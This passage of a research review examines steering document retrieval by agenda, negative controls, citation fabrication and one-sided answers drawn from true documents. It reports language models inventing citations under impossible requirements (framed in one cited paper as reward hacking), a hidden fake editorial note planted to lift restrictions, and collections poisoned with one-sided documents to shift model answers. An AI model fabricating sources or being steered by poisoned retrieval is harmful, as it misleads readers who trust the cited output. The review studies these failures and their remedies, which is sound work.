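The same formula could include a question about viewpoint, such as "Does this document support the claim?" This is an inference from the design, because InfoSearch has no viewpoint conditions and nobody has tested the method on one. In the made-up "violent suppression" example, one news item reports that marchers were held without charge and the other reports a minister's denial. Both could get 0.9 for the topic. If the judge gave the report of the arrests a 0.7 probability of supporting the claim and the report of the denial 0.1, multiplying by the topic score would give 0.63 and 0.09. The report of the arrests would then rank first, whereas BM25 puts the denial first.

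To reverse such a request, the system would use one minus the probability of "yes", as it does for any condition that excludes something. That works for "Does the document mention the product?", because every document either does or doesn't. But an article that doesn't support a claim may be neutral rather than opposed to it. A report on the route of the march, with 0.9 for the topic and 0.05 for support, would score $0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.86$ on the reversed request, above the minister's denial at $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. A user who wants opposing documents would need a separate question about whether a document opposes the claim.

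The judge may be unable to answer the question at all, which is the larger uncertainty. Splitting a request helps only if each part is easy enough to judge, and most of the evidence on yes-or-no questions comes from keyword conditions. Removing these questions reduced the keyword score from 58.3 to 4.1 but hardly changed the scores for audience and language conditions. It is much easier to tell whether a document mentions a product than whether it supports a claim. The reranker that Sparacino and colleagues tested misjudged support over a third of the time.

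A question about viewpoint would also take more computation than one about format. The judge describes a document's audience, format and source once, and the system reuses those answers for every later search. Whether a document supports a claim depends on the claim, so the judge would have to assess each of the 100 documents again for every new agenda.

### Training models to follow instructions

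Ahmed and Al Musaddiq did no training, but other researchers train the ranking model itself, and even a small amount of data can help. Weller and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 1,800 examples, which raised its p-MRR on FollowIR from 10.1 to 12.2 and slightly improved its relevance. Zhuang, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a larger set of about 39,000 correct examples in *Towards Better Instruction Following Retrieval Models*. For each one they made two wrong versions, one with an altered instruction and one with an altered query, so that a model has to use both. They report p-MRR gains of 9.0 points for embedding models and 4.2 for generative language models.

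Ordinary search data can undo this kind of training. Zeng and colleagues, who trained small embedding retrievers on reversed instructions, also tried a mix in which half of the examples had no instructions:

| Training data | FollowIR | InfoSearch, length | InfoSearch, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Half without instructions | 5.3 | −23.2 | −49.7 |
| Half with reversed instructions | 8.3 | 31.9 | 12.1 |

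All figures are p-MRR. The mixed data did no harm on FollowIR, but it produced a model that moved documents in the wrong direction on InfoSearch. Zeng and colleagues explain that training on examples without instructions rewards a model for matching the query regardless of the instruction. That would account for a score near zero, but the keyword score is strongly negative, which suggests that the model, like BM25, also searched for words it should have avoided. A second retriever showed the same pattern, so the result isn't specific to one model.

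The most detailed recent work on a trained reranker comes from the software company SAP. In *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026) trained a reranker with 1 billion parameters in two stages. They first improved a teacher model with 4 billion parameters by having a language model grade its rankings on about 89,000 examples. They then had the small model sample several rankings according to its own scores, judged each ranking by the teacher's relevance scores, and trained the small model to make the better ones more likely. This let the small model learn from its own mistakes instead of only copying the teacher's preferred rankings.

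NDCG@6, which covers the first six results, rose from 0.697 to 0.762 on 9,861 held-out queries. On 869 queries from eleven datasets outside the training data, it rose from 0.712 to 0.767, higher than the scores of two rerankers seven times the size. The small model took 9 milliseconds per query, compared with 27 for the teacher.

These gains don't show that the model became more sensitive to instructions. Prabhakar and colleagues report how well it ranked under each instruction, but not p-MRR or any other comparison of rankings under different instructions. On the InfoSearch queries, its score went from 0.835 to 0.831 after training, although the training data included more than 4,000 InfoSearch examples. All eleven models they compared scored between 0.808 and 0.848 on these queries. On WISE, which does compare rankings under different instructions, the rerankers Ahmed and Al Musaddiq compared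 ranged from −6.5 to 50.9. The sets of models are different, but the contrast suggests that relevance scores are a poor measure of how well a model follows these conditions. The candidate lists were also very short, with a median of three documents, which limits how much rankings can differ in quality.

The teacher was unreliable on a few kinds of search very unlike its training data. On LitSearch, a set of literature searches, the teacher scored 0.125 after training, while the small model scored 0.982 before training and 0.995 after.

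In ArguAna, one of the eleven outside datasets, the instruction is to find documents that refute a given claim. The small model improved from 0.374 to 0.462, and the teacher reached 0.600. The small model's gain is encouraging for steering by viewpoint, but the instruction always asks for refutation, so a model could improve by learning what a typical counterargument looks like, without using the instruction. Testing the same model with an instruction to find support for the same claims, among the same candidates, would show whether the instruction made the difference.

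## Asking for what the sources do not support

In most of the benchmarks above, a right answer always exists. SwitchIR includes a document for each direction, and PIR has a correct document for every perspective. But a real user who asks for coverage showing that a policy worked may be searching a collection that contains none.

In a *negative control*, the researcher deliberately asks for something the sources do not support and checks whether the request fails, as it should. Two experiments from 2026 include a negative control. The first tests a program that selects news articles, and the second tests language models that write text with citations.

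### Two agendas that the news contradicts

Two of the six agendas in the Cuban-protest study were controls:

- Protests Failing: "Cuban protests losing momentum"
- Regime Popular: "Cuban government maintaining popular support"

Keith-Norambuena and colleagues chose perspectives that the articles do not support, since the articles mostly report growing protests and opposition to the government. On the 1-to-10 alignment score, storylines steered by keywords averaged 2.24 and those steered by the language model averaged 2.49. Both are below the 3 to 5 that the judges were supposed to give when articles were only on the right subject. Keith-Norambuena and colleagues conclude that steering "cannot fabricate unsupported narratives".

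Regime Popular did worst, with a mean of 1.94. Protests Failing must therefore have averaged about 2.5 to 2.8, depending on whether that mean includes the unsteered storylines. The collection runs to late 2021, months after the large protests in July, so a few articles may well report that the protests had lost momentum.

The authors also point out that the two steering methods differed by only 0.25 points on these agendas. But the methods differed by just 0.26 points on the literal agendas, which the collection supports well, so a small difference between them is weak evidence about whether an agenda has support. Comparing each method with no steering is more useful.

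The paper doesn't report an unsteered score for the contradicted agendas, but one can estimate it. The unsteered average over all six agendas is 4.48. There are three types with two agendas each, so the three averages must add up to $3 \times 4.48 = 13.44$. If the labels on the paper's scatter plot are averages for each method and type of agenda, they imply unsteered scores of about 7.02 for the literal agendas and 4.55 for those needing inference. That leaves

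$$13.44 - 7.02 - 4.55 = 1.87$$

| Agendas | No steering (estimated) | Keyword matching | Model steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 7.02 | 6.91 | 6.65 |
| Needing inference | 4.55 | 4.78 | 5.25 |
| Contradicted | 1.87 | 2.24 | 2.49 |

If the labels are instead the model's results on four separate agendas, the unsteered score for the contradicted agendas is between 1.4 and 2.1. Steering raised the score under both readings.

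On the first reading, the model raised the score on contradicted agendas by 0.62 points, almost as much as the 0.70 it gained on agendas needing inference. The contradicted agendas would then account for about two thirds of the model's overall lead over no steering. If scores vary as much here as they seem to on Regime Crackdown, 0.62 is about three standard errors, so the gain probably isn't noise.

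The steered storylines still argued very weakly for these agendas, but steering apparently brought in a few more favourable articles or kept out some unfavourable ones. The paper also describes steering as something that "amplifies perspectives present in the data", which fits the result better than the claim about fabrication does.

### Why a selector cannot invent an article

There is a good argument, independent of the scores, that steering can't fabricate content. The model receives numbered titles and returns only the numbers in a new order, and the program then looks up the matching articles. A model that makes mistakes, or that somebody deliberately misleads, can rank the articles badly, but it can't add an article or change a sentence in one. Testing can't guarantee this for a model that writes text, because a model that made no errors in its last 60 citations may still make one in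 the next 60.

The guarantee holds only if the program, not the model, handles the documents. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database of publications can still corrupt or invent details while it processes the search results. The model in the Cuban study could have made the same kind of error if it had typed out the titles of its chosen articles instead of their numbers.

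Real articles can still form a misleading story, so the control tests something that the program's design can't guarantee. The judges rated how persuasive each storyline was and whether the selection of articles framed the agenda favourably. The program had 64 pairs of end points from which to build such a story for each contradicted agenda, but on average it fell far short. The low scores also show that the judges didn't reward storylines just for having an agenda, which makes their higher scores elsewhere more credible.

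### What the low scores leave open

The score measures how much support the judges found in the selected articles, so it depends mainly on what the collection contains. If somebody added thirty articles from a state newspaper about large rallies for the government, Regime Popular might score 7 with the same program and the same model. The low scores are not evidence that the system can't invent articles, because every article would have been real at any score.

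It also depends on which articles the program can reach from the fixed end points, five candidates at a time. The dozen articles most favorable to the Cuban government could make a stronger case than any storyline in the experiment. Letting the model choose freely from all 418 articles would show how far selection can steer a storyline and would be a harder test of the paper's conclusion.

The scores also do not show that the model would decline an impossible request, because the prompt gave it no way to decline and required it to rank every candidate from best to worst. Even if the model recognised that all five articles contradicted the agenda, it still had to put one of them first. The user would get about a dozen articles in the same format as for a well-supported agenda, and would not see the judges' warning that the articles argue for something else.

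A program could fairly easily warn the user when almost no candidate supports the agenda. The paper's reasoning prompt already makes the model judge whether each candidate does, so the program could count those answers.

Another option is to have a judge score the finished storyline and reject it below some cutoff, but this would make a fair number of mistakes. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.7, averaging 5.25 for agendas that need inference and 2.49 for those the sources contradict. A cutoff of 4 would then reject about 23% of the storylines in the first group and accept about 19% in the second. The 19% is probably too high, since scores near the bottom of the scale have less room to vary.

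### When a writer has to cite something

In *Paper Pilot*, which presents a set of rules and approval steps for drafting scientific papers with a language model, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) asked language models for a survey that their sources could not fully support. A model received the details of four real papers from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and had to write about 600 words on related work. The survey had to cover six named subtopics with at least one citation for each, but none of the four papers supported the last two.

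There were three such scenarios and two system prompts. One prompt asked for polished, well-cited prose and allowed the model to cite any literature it knew. The other set out Paper Pilot's rules, including one to mark any unsupported subtopic with a placeholder describing the missing evidence. For each combination of scenario and prompt, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten drafts and GPT-5.2 wrote five, for a total of 90.

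A program scored the drafts without using a language model. It extracted every arXiv identifier from a draft, counted each one once, and looked it up. It counted a citation as fabricated if the identifier didn't exist or belonged to a paper with a different author or year. It put real papers other than the four papers in a separate category.

| Model | Prompt | Fabricated citations | Unsupported subtopics flagged |
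|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Without rules | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | With rules | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | Without rules | 34 of 135 (25%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | With rules | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

Without the rules, neither model flagged any of the 90 unsupported subtopics. GPT-4o-mini ignored the demand for citations and wrote confident prose with no source. GPT-5.2 provided citations but made some of them up. Seven of its 34 fabricated citations had identifiers that don't exist. The other 27 attached invented details to a real identifier. For example, a supposed 2011 paper by "Kwiatkowska et al." had the identifier of an unrelated bioinformatics paper.

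Jha and colleagues suggest that the more capable model fabricated more because it tried harder to meet an impossible requirement. That fits the drafts, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and both are now well behind the best models.

The 25% fabrication rate understates how unreliable GPT-5.2 was when it went beyond its sources, because the total includes 60 citations of the supplied papers, all four in each of the 15 drafts. The other 75 citations came from the model's memory. Of these, 41 were to real papers outside the set and 34, or 45%, were fabricated.

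With the rules, the models fabricated none of their 168 citations, but only 60 of those citations are evidence that the rules prevent fabrication. The other 108 came from GPT-4o-mini, which fabricated nothing without the rules either. GPT-5.2 produced the 60, and its fabrications fell from 34 in 135 citations without the rules to 0 in 60 with them. Even these 60 are limited evidence, because they repeat at most twelve papers, four from each of three scenarios. The model mostly had to copy an author, a year and an identifier correctly from its prompt.

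The rules had the model choose its citations from four supplied papers, so it had no need to invent any. The scoring, however, checks only whether a cited paper exists and its details are right. It would count a citation as correct even if the paper didn't contain the finding attributed to it. Zero fabricated citations is therefore a much weaker result than faithfulness, which also requires the source to support the sentence.

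### Which part of the rules made the difference

The two prompts differ in several ways at once:

- The rules allow only the supplied papers, whereas the other prompt permits any literature.
- They forbid the model to invent or recall a citation from memory.
- They offer the placeholder as a way to handle a subtopic without support.
- They state that a draft with an outside citation fails, while one with placeholders is acceptable.

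The last point matters because the user still demanded a citation for every subtopic. The rules specified which demand to drop when the model couldn't meet them all, but the other prompt didn't. That prompt also didn't mention flagging gaps, so the zero out of 90 shows only that the models never flagged one without being asked, not that they would have refused to.

The experiment doesn't show whether the restriction or the placeholder had the larger effect. Testing them separately would take four prompts: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. With only the restriction, a model might cite one of the four papers for a subtopic that none of them supports, which would be hard to detect in the scoring. With only the placeholder, it might still cite a paper from memory when its confidence was high.

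A preliminary test in the same paper suggests that a placeholder option isn't always enough. The models had to report five findings from a made-up table of results, but the table lacked the data, such as a p-value or a running time, for two of them. Without rules, GPT-4o-mini invented a number for all 60 missing findings and GPT-5.2 for 22 of 30. With rules, GPT-5.2 invented none, but GPT-4o-mini still invented 16.

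The rules can also fail when the user insists. In another test, the user replied that the editor would not accept the placeholders and that each one needed a real citation. GPT-4o-mini then replaced the placeholders with citations for 26 of 36 unsupported subtopics. Only four of its citations were fabricated, so most must have been real papers from outside the set. GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24 subtopics, and its other replies were requests for more papers. But neither model followed a fake editorial note, hidden among the supplied papers, that lifted the restriction.

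A user with a strong agenda might well insist in this way. In the Cuban study, insisting could at most have reordered real articles, because the program enforced the limit. Paper Pilot's limit is only an instruction to the model, and it would be much harder to break if a program rejected every draft containing an identifier from outside the list.

The two controls also differ in that the Cuban agendas contradict the collection, while the subtopics in Paper Pilot are only missing from the supplied papers. A writing model may notice a contradiction more easily than an omission, because the sources contain evidence against the request. One could test this by having a model write an account of the Cuban government's popularity from the same news articles, with and without permission to report that the articles don't support such an account.

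### What makes models fabricate citations

Asking a model for citations is a major cause of fabricated ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight models. The nine versions trained to follow instructions gave at least one fabricated citation in 34% of answers to the plain question, and in 74% when the prompt also asked for at least two citations.

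Longer answers don't explain the rise. A prompt that asked for a thorough answer of similar length, without mentioning sources, led to fabrication in about 45% of answers. The absolute rates are uncertain because a language model made many of the judgments about fabrication, and only about 80% of what it flagged was actually fabricated. The differences between prompts are more reliable.

Part of the rise comes from answers having more citations. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is fabricated. If each citation has a 30% chance of being fabricated, 30% of answers with one citation would count, compared with 66% of answers with three. In a larger analysis with fifteen versions, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio for the effect from 6.75 to 2.28. A rule like Paper Pilot's, that every subtopic must have a citation, could therefore increase fabrication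 just by increasing the number of citations.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found an even sharper contrast. Ten models produced no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any, and Naser concludes that the prompt causes the fabrication. Naboulsi's 34% for plain questions seems to contradict this, probably because many of those questions were about specific works and so invited a citation without explicitly requesting one.

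Fabrication also depends on the kind of source requested. In Naser's audit, models fabricated 74% of citations when asked for "recent and influential" references and 55% when asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, and all ten models did worse on recent work. Both rates are well above the 42% for the whole audit, so they must come from a subset of the prompts. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports that restricting the dates of sources sharply reduced the share of citations that could be verified, while the models continued to cite in the requested format. An agenda also restricts which sources fit, so a very specific one might have a similar effect on a model that cites from memory, though neither study tested this.

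Choosing a different model can change the rate of fabricated citations more than rewording the request does. Among the models Naser tested, the rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, at 49%. *GhostCite* (2026) reports rates from 14% to 95% across thirteen models. In that study, online search and prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect, so search access doesn't guarantee real citations.

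Letting a model answer that no source exists helps only if the model can detect when that is true. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested three models on which article of a data-protection law covered a given matter, and always permitted the answer "no such article". When no article was correct, the models gave that answer 89% of the time for the European Union's GDPR but only 50% of the time for the Saudi data-protection law. In 48% of their answers to these questions about the Saudi law, they named a wrong article.

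The language of the question made little difference, but knowledge of the law did. When the answer existed, the models found the right article for 94 to 100% of GDPR questions and 7 to 40% of Saudi ones. Their stated confidence did not help identify fabricated citations, because they gave 91% of them a confidence of at least 80%. These models answered from memory, without the text of either law, whereas the models in Paper Pilot had the details of all four papers, which probably made it much easier to recognise that two subtopics had no support.

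## One-sided answers built from true documents

In the earlier example of ten articles about a policy, a paragraph with accurate citations still misrepresented the coverage because all its sources took the same side. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the mix of evidence affects what a model writes. They present it as a security study, but it is also a clean test of this effect, because they keep the questions and search method the same while changing the balance of documents.

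Yang and colleagues used 210 questions on 42 disputed topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. The debate documents in the collection were originally almost evenly split, with 738 supporting and 740 opposing. The researchers then made versions of the collection with extra documents on only one side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 extra documents and concluded that the sources backed every factual claim and that each document clearly argued for its intended side. For each question, the search passed five documents to a language model, which had to answer from them in three to five sentences.

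Another model, GPT-5-mini, labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The *stance score* is the average:

$$s = \frac{\text{supporting answers} - \text{opposing answers}}{\text{all scored answers}}$$

With five supporting answers, three neutral and two opposing, the score is $(5-2)/10 = 0.3$. Refusals don't count, so if one of the neutral answers had been a refusal, the score would be $3/9 \approx 0.33$. A score near zero doesn't show that any single answer was balanced, because five supporting and five opposing answers score 0, just as ten neutral ones do.

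### How far the answers moved

Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions at four levels of added evidence. Each percentage is the share of a topic's debate documents that were added, averaged over the topics.

| Share of added documents | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

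The score with the original collection was +0.043. The rise to +0.373 means that at least 35 of the 210 answers changed, or about 70 if each moved by only one step, such as from neutral to supporting. At the highest level, the collection itself changed fairly little, with supporting documents going from 50% to 58% of those that took a side.

The search favoured the added documents, so the model received a more lopsided mix than that. The added documents made up 35% of what it received in the supporting version and 28% in the opposing one.

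Yang and colleagues tested four models from other companies, only at the 18.9% level, and all four shifted in the direction of the evidence. A model's own leanings affect its scores on both versions, so the difference between the two scores is more informative than how far each is from zero. From the opposing to the supporting version, the score rose by 0.41 for Gemma 4 31B and by about 0.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

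A language model wrote the added documents, which were all between 45 and 82 words long. Slanted articles by human writers vary much more and might shift answers by a different amount.

### Why a faithfulness check passes these answers

A faithfulness check compares an answer only with the documents the model received, so a one-sided answer passes if each of its claims matches one of those documents.

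*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes a conservative German newspaper's article that misled readers with accurate figures. The article reported a poll in which half of those surveyed called the public broadcaster ARD's programmes balanced and 22% found them left-leaning. It left out the 19% who found them conservative, so readers got the impression of a left-wing lean when opinion was split almost evenly.

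Some checks also miss opposing evidence that the model did receive. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used metrics count a claim as supported if any one document supports it. In the paper's example, a response gets a perfect score from such a metric even though other documents in the same set contradict four of its six claims.

### Balancing the documents

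Yang and colleagues propose balancing the search results before passing them to the model. A small classifier labels the top 20 results by stance, and the system picks the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a group has too few documents, the system looks further down, to rank 50. They also add an instruction to the prompt that warns the model of a possible imbalance and tells it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

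Across the four levels and two directions, the full remedy moved the stance score 0.106 to 0.350 closer to zero. All eight shifts except the two at the 6.4% level were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Most of the effect comes from the documents, as these scores for the 18.9% level show:

| What the model received | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
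|---|---|---|
| Top five results | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five results and the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced five | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced five and the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction achieved little by itself, probably because a model that has to answer from five documents can't supply arguments that those documents lack.

Choosing documents that differ in content is not a reliable substitute for balancing. Yang and colleagues also tried a standard method that avoids picking texts similar to those already chosen. In the opposing version, it selected slightly fewer of the added documents than balancing did, but the score stayed at −0.148 because two documents can make different arguments for the same side. In the supporting version, the two methods did about equally well.

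Balancing depends on the classifier, which can mislabel a document that argues for one thing by attacking another. On a question about electronic voting, two documents defended voting machines by criticising online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposing, so the model received four supporting documents and one neutral document. At least one label was wrong in 23% to 30% of the sets of five.

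The remedy seems to do little harm on the original collection, with nothing added. It raised a model's rating of how many relevant arguments the answers covered from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 and hardly changed the rating for source support.

### When equal numbers mislead

The debate documents were evenly split between sides, so equal numbers from each side were also the correct proportions. The experiment therefore can't show which to aim for when a collection is uneven for good reason.

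Suppose 95 studies find that a medicine works and 5 find that it doesn't. If an answer cites five studies and reserves two of those places for the dissenting side, it gives 40% of the space to 5% of the findings. Choosing the five at random would leave out the dissenting side 77% of the time. With so few places, a better answer would state the proportions in words, whichever studies it cites.

Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, argue that the right mix of documents depends on the question. More evidence should make the system more certain when a question has one true answer, but should give a more accurate picture of how opinions differ when the question is what people think. For opinion questions, they therefore want the selected documents to match the spread of views in the collection.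 They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of documents that would have to change position times how far they would have to move. If supporters are at +1 and opponents at −1, and the collection is split 80 to 20, an evenly split selection has a distance of $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$, because 30% of the documents would have to move from one side to the other.

Their own system labels documents by the opinions they contain before the search. It reduced this distance by 18 to 48% on seller forums and hotel reviews. But on the forums, although the opinions were better balanced, the retrieved documents covered fewer business-size categories, 68% instead of 78%.

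Selecting documents in proportion to the views in a collection also assumes that the collection is a fair sample of opinion. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues it wasn't, so a proportional selection would have reproduced the added bias. Selecting equal numbers from each side is safer when the collection mostly reflects who publishes the most, or when the question is about values and the user wants the best argument on each side. For a factual question with strong evidence, equal numbers suggest a dispute that the evidence doesn't support.

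Proportions can mislead too, because one document may carry far more evidence than another. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures the weight that a model gives to a study by how much the study changes the model's probability $p$ for a hypothesis:

$$w = \ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

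A large trial that raises the probability from 50% to 90% has a weight of 2.2. A weak study that would lower it from 50% to 45% has a weight of −0.2. One such trial and four such studies add up to 1.4, or a probability of 80%, even though four of the five documents point the other way. The formula measures how much each document changes the model's probability, which may differ from how much it should.

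Models may avoid false balance even without a quota. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who expressed scepticism about science, and none of the models gave the sceptical side more space. Llama's answers even stated the scientific consensus about three times as often. Always requiring two documents per side could introduce an error that these models weren't making.

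### Narrowing that nobody asked for

A model can also narrow the evidence when the prompt doesn't favor a view and the document collection isn't biased. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write short reviews and position pieces on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. For each text, a model saw 30 papers drawn at random from a set of 120 and could cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the author names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts so that a model couldn't simply pick famous papers.

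All eleven models favoured mostly the same few papers. The twelve most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of a model's citations, compared with 15.6% if it had chosen at random. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 papers got no citations, although each appeared about 30 times. The models' preferences correlated at 0.65 on average, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same one.

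The models' preference comes from what the abstracts say. It remained after the abstracts were reworded, and when the researchers moved an abstract to a different place in the experiment, the preference moved with it. The models tended to favour papers on core methods and theory over applied work.

Eight experts chose papers from the same lists for 53 of the texts, and their combined choices were about as spread out as random ones. This suggests that the favoured papers were not simply the most relevant, but the evidence is not decisive, because a careless reader would also choose almost at random and one person did 41 of the 53 texts. The cap also matters, because without it models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no clear favourites.

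Combining several models' choices only partly reduces the excess overlap between reference lists. An equal mix of all eleven models removed 28% of it, and the best mix left more than half. Evaluations of steering should therefore compare an agenda's results with the model's default selection. Otherwise, a preference the model already had can look like an effect of the agenda.

### Whether LLM judges notice selective truth

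An LLM judge, a language model that checks another system's output, could in principle catch what a faithfulness check misses. This is easiest when the judge sees evidence from both sides. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges 150 claims with evidence that the dataset labels as conflicting, and let them answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "insufficient". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a caveat about long use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three judges answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 96%.

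The panel chose one side for 18.7% of the conflicting claims. Four newer models, each judging alone, did so more often: Mistral Small 4 for 21.3%, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 for about 30%, and gpt-oss-120b for 48.0%. The prompt explained the "conflicting" label in detail, with three examples. When Xu only named the four labels in the prompt, the rates for the newer models rose to about 60%.

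Models that gave one-sided verdicts could often detect the conflict in the evidence. When Xu asked separately whether the same evidence contained both real support and real refutation, GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45, with quotations from both sides each time. The test didn't work reliably for the other two models. Xu ran all four with little or no reasoning before the verdict, so they might do better with more. Nobody has independently checked the "conflicting" labels, and some of the claims may deserve a one-sided verdict.

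Asking the model a narrower question gives better results. Liu and colleagues split an answer into single claims and have a model label each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim counts as conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, this method gave the right result for 93% of 2,293 examples. It judges every pair of claim and document separately, so long answers require many model calls. It also treats all sources as equally reliable, so one conspiracy site is enough to make a claim "conflicting". A second score, the share of contradicting documents, does however distinguish an even split (0.5) from nine supporting documents and one contradicting document (0.1).

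Liu and colleagues also told models to be balanced when writing reports from conflicting documents. Under the strictest instructions, the share of conflicting claims fell only from 51% to 50% in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports and rose from 54% to 56% in Qwen3-32B's. The way conflicts are counted may partly explain these results. A fair sentence such as "Source A reports a benefit, and source B reports none" counts as two conflicts when it is split into two claims.

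A one-sided answer misleads mainly by omission, and omissions are much harder to detect than added or altered facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on notes of medical consultations, with the full transcript available. The judges scored a note below the correct version 79 to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

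Fox and colleagues improved on this by having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 25% of the notes with a missing fact and raised false alarms on 3% of complete notes. Another caught 37% and raised false alarms on 6%.

The same procedure could work for one-sided answers: list the main arguments in the whole collection, then check which of them the answer includes. The judge would need documents that the writing model never received.

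### When the user asked for one side

Someone preparing for a debate may ask for only the best arguments for a policy, and a one-sided selection meets that request. AI companies broadly accept such requests. Anthropic tells its Claude models to give the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI wants its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda", while *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists a rule that they should "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". On this view, a slant is acceptable when the user chose it, because that user knows the other side is missing and can ask for it.

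The first argument against one-sided answers is that they can mislead people who didn't request them. Suppose a user asks the model for only one side of an issue and pastes its paragraph into a briefing for a city council. The councillors see accurate sentences with real citations and have no way of knowing what the user asked for, so the paragraph misleads them even though it didn't mislead the user. Readers may also be slow to object, since *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites evidence that people judge cherry-picked facts far less harshly than false ones.

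Judges know that a lawyer's brief argues for a client, but a cited paragraph from an AI model looks like a neutral summary. This difference weakens the argument that users who request a one-sided briefing are responsible for it, as a lawyer is for a brief.

The companies' rules on hidden influence cover part of this problem. OpenAI (2025) says a model must not quietly follow a developer's instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless the instructions are explicitly marked as confidential. This rule would apply to a news app with a secret agenda in its prompt, though the exception could weaken it. The rule doesn't help the councillors, because in their case the user wrote the agenda. Under Anthropic's broader test, influence is suspect if the person influenced would be upset to learn of it, as the councillors probably would be but the debater wouldn't.

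Both views allow a simple precaution, which is to state the selection in the text. In the ten-article example, the paragraph could begin, "Four of the ten articles found defend the policy, and this summary covers three of them." The user still gets the requested case. This disclosure is safer in the first sentence than in a note beside the answer, because people who copy the paragraph are more likely to copy its first sentence than a separate note.

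## Summarising one political side of an issue

A user who asks for one side's case may get a summary that omits that side's arguments or credits the side with arguments it never made. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested which automatic measures detect these errors and which ways of generating summaries reduce them. In their task, a model receives labelled sets of left-leaning and right-leaning opinion pieces on one topic and must summarise only one side's case in a single sentence.

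The articles come from POLISUM, a dataset of 907 American political controversies with about five passages per side. Deas and McKeown (2024) introduced it in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*. They tested eleven models, and all had trouble staying faithful to the intended side.

### Counting the points in a summary

Ri and colleagues score a summary by its *key points*, which are the main arguments that articles make for the requested side. If those articles contain $K$ key points, and the summary includes $k_g$ of them plus $k_b$ points that don't belong, then

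$$\text{coverage} = \frac{k_g}{K}, \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \frac{k_g}{k_g + k_b}$$

Suppose the left's articles on a housing bill make five points, and a summary includes three of them plus one false point. Its coverage is 3/5 = 0.60 and its faithfulness is 3/4 = 0.75.

In a summary of one side, a point taken from the other side counts as false, even if it appears in one of the supplied articles. If the claim that the bill will raise rents appears only in the right's articles, then "The left argues that the bill will raise rents" is a misattribution. An automatic checker will catch this error only if it compares the summary with the left's articles alone. If it also uses the right's articles, it could find support for the rent claim there and approve the sentence.

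Because faithfulness is a ratio, it can rise even if no error is removed. Adding a fourth true point to the example raises it from 0.75 to 0.80 while the false point remains.

### Test summaries with known scores

To find out which automatic measures work, Ri and colleagues needed summaries whose true scores they already knew. They made them in four steps:

1. Five graduate students each read ten sets of articles and highlighted the excerpt that best expressed each article's argument for its side. Some articles had none.
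2. A language model rewrote each excerpt as a one-line key point.
3. The model also wrote a reversed version of each point.
4. The researchers combined chosen numbers of true and false points into summaries. The false points were either reversed ones or key points from the other side.

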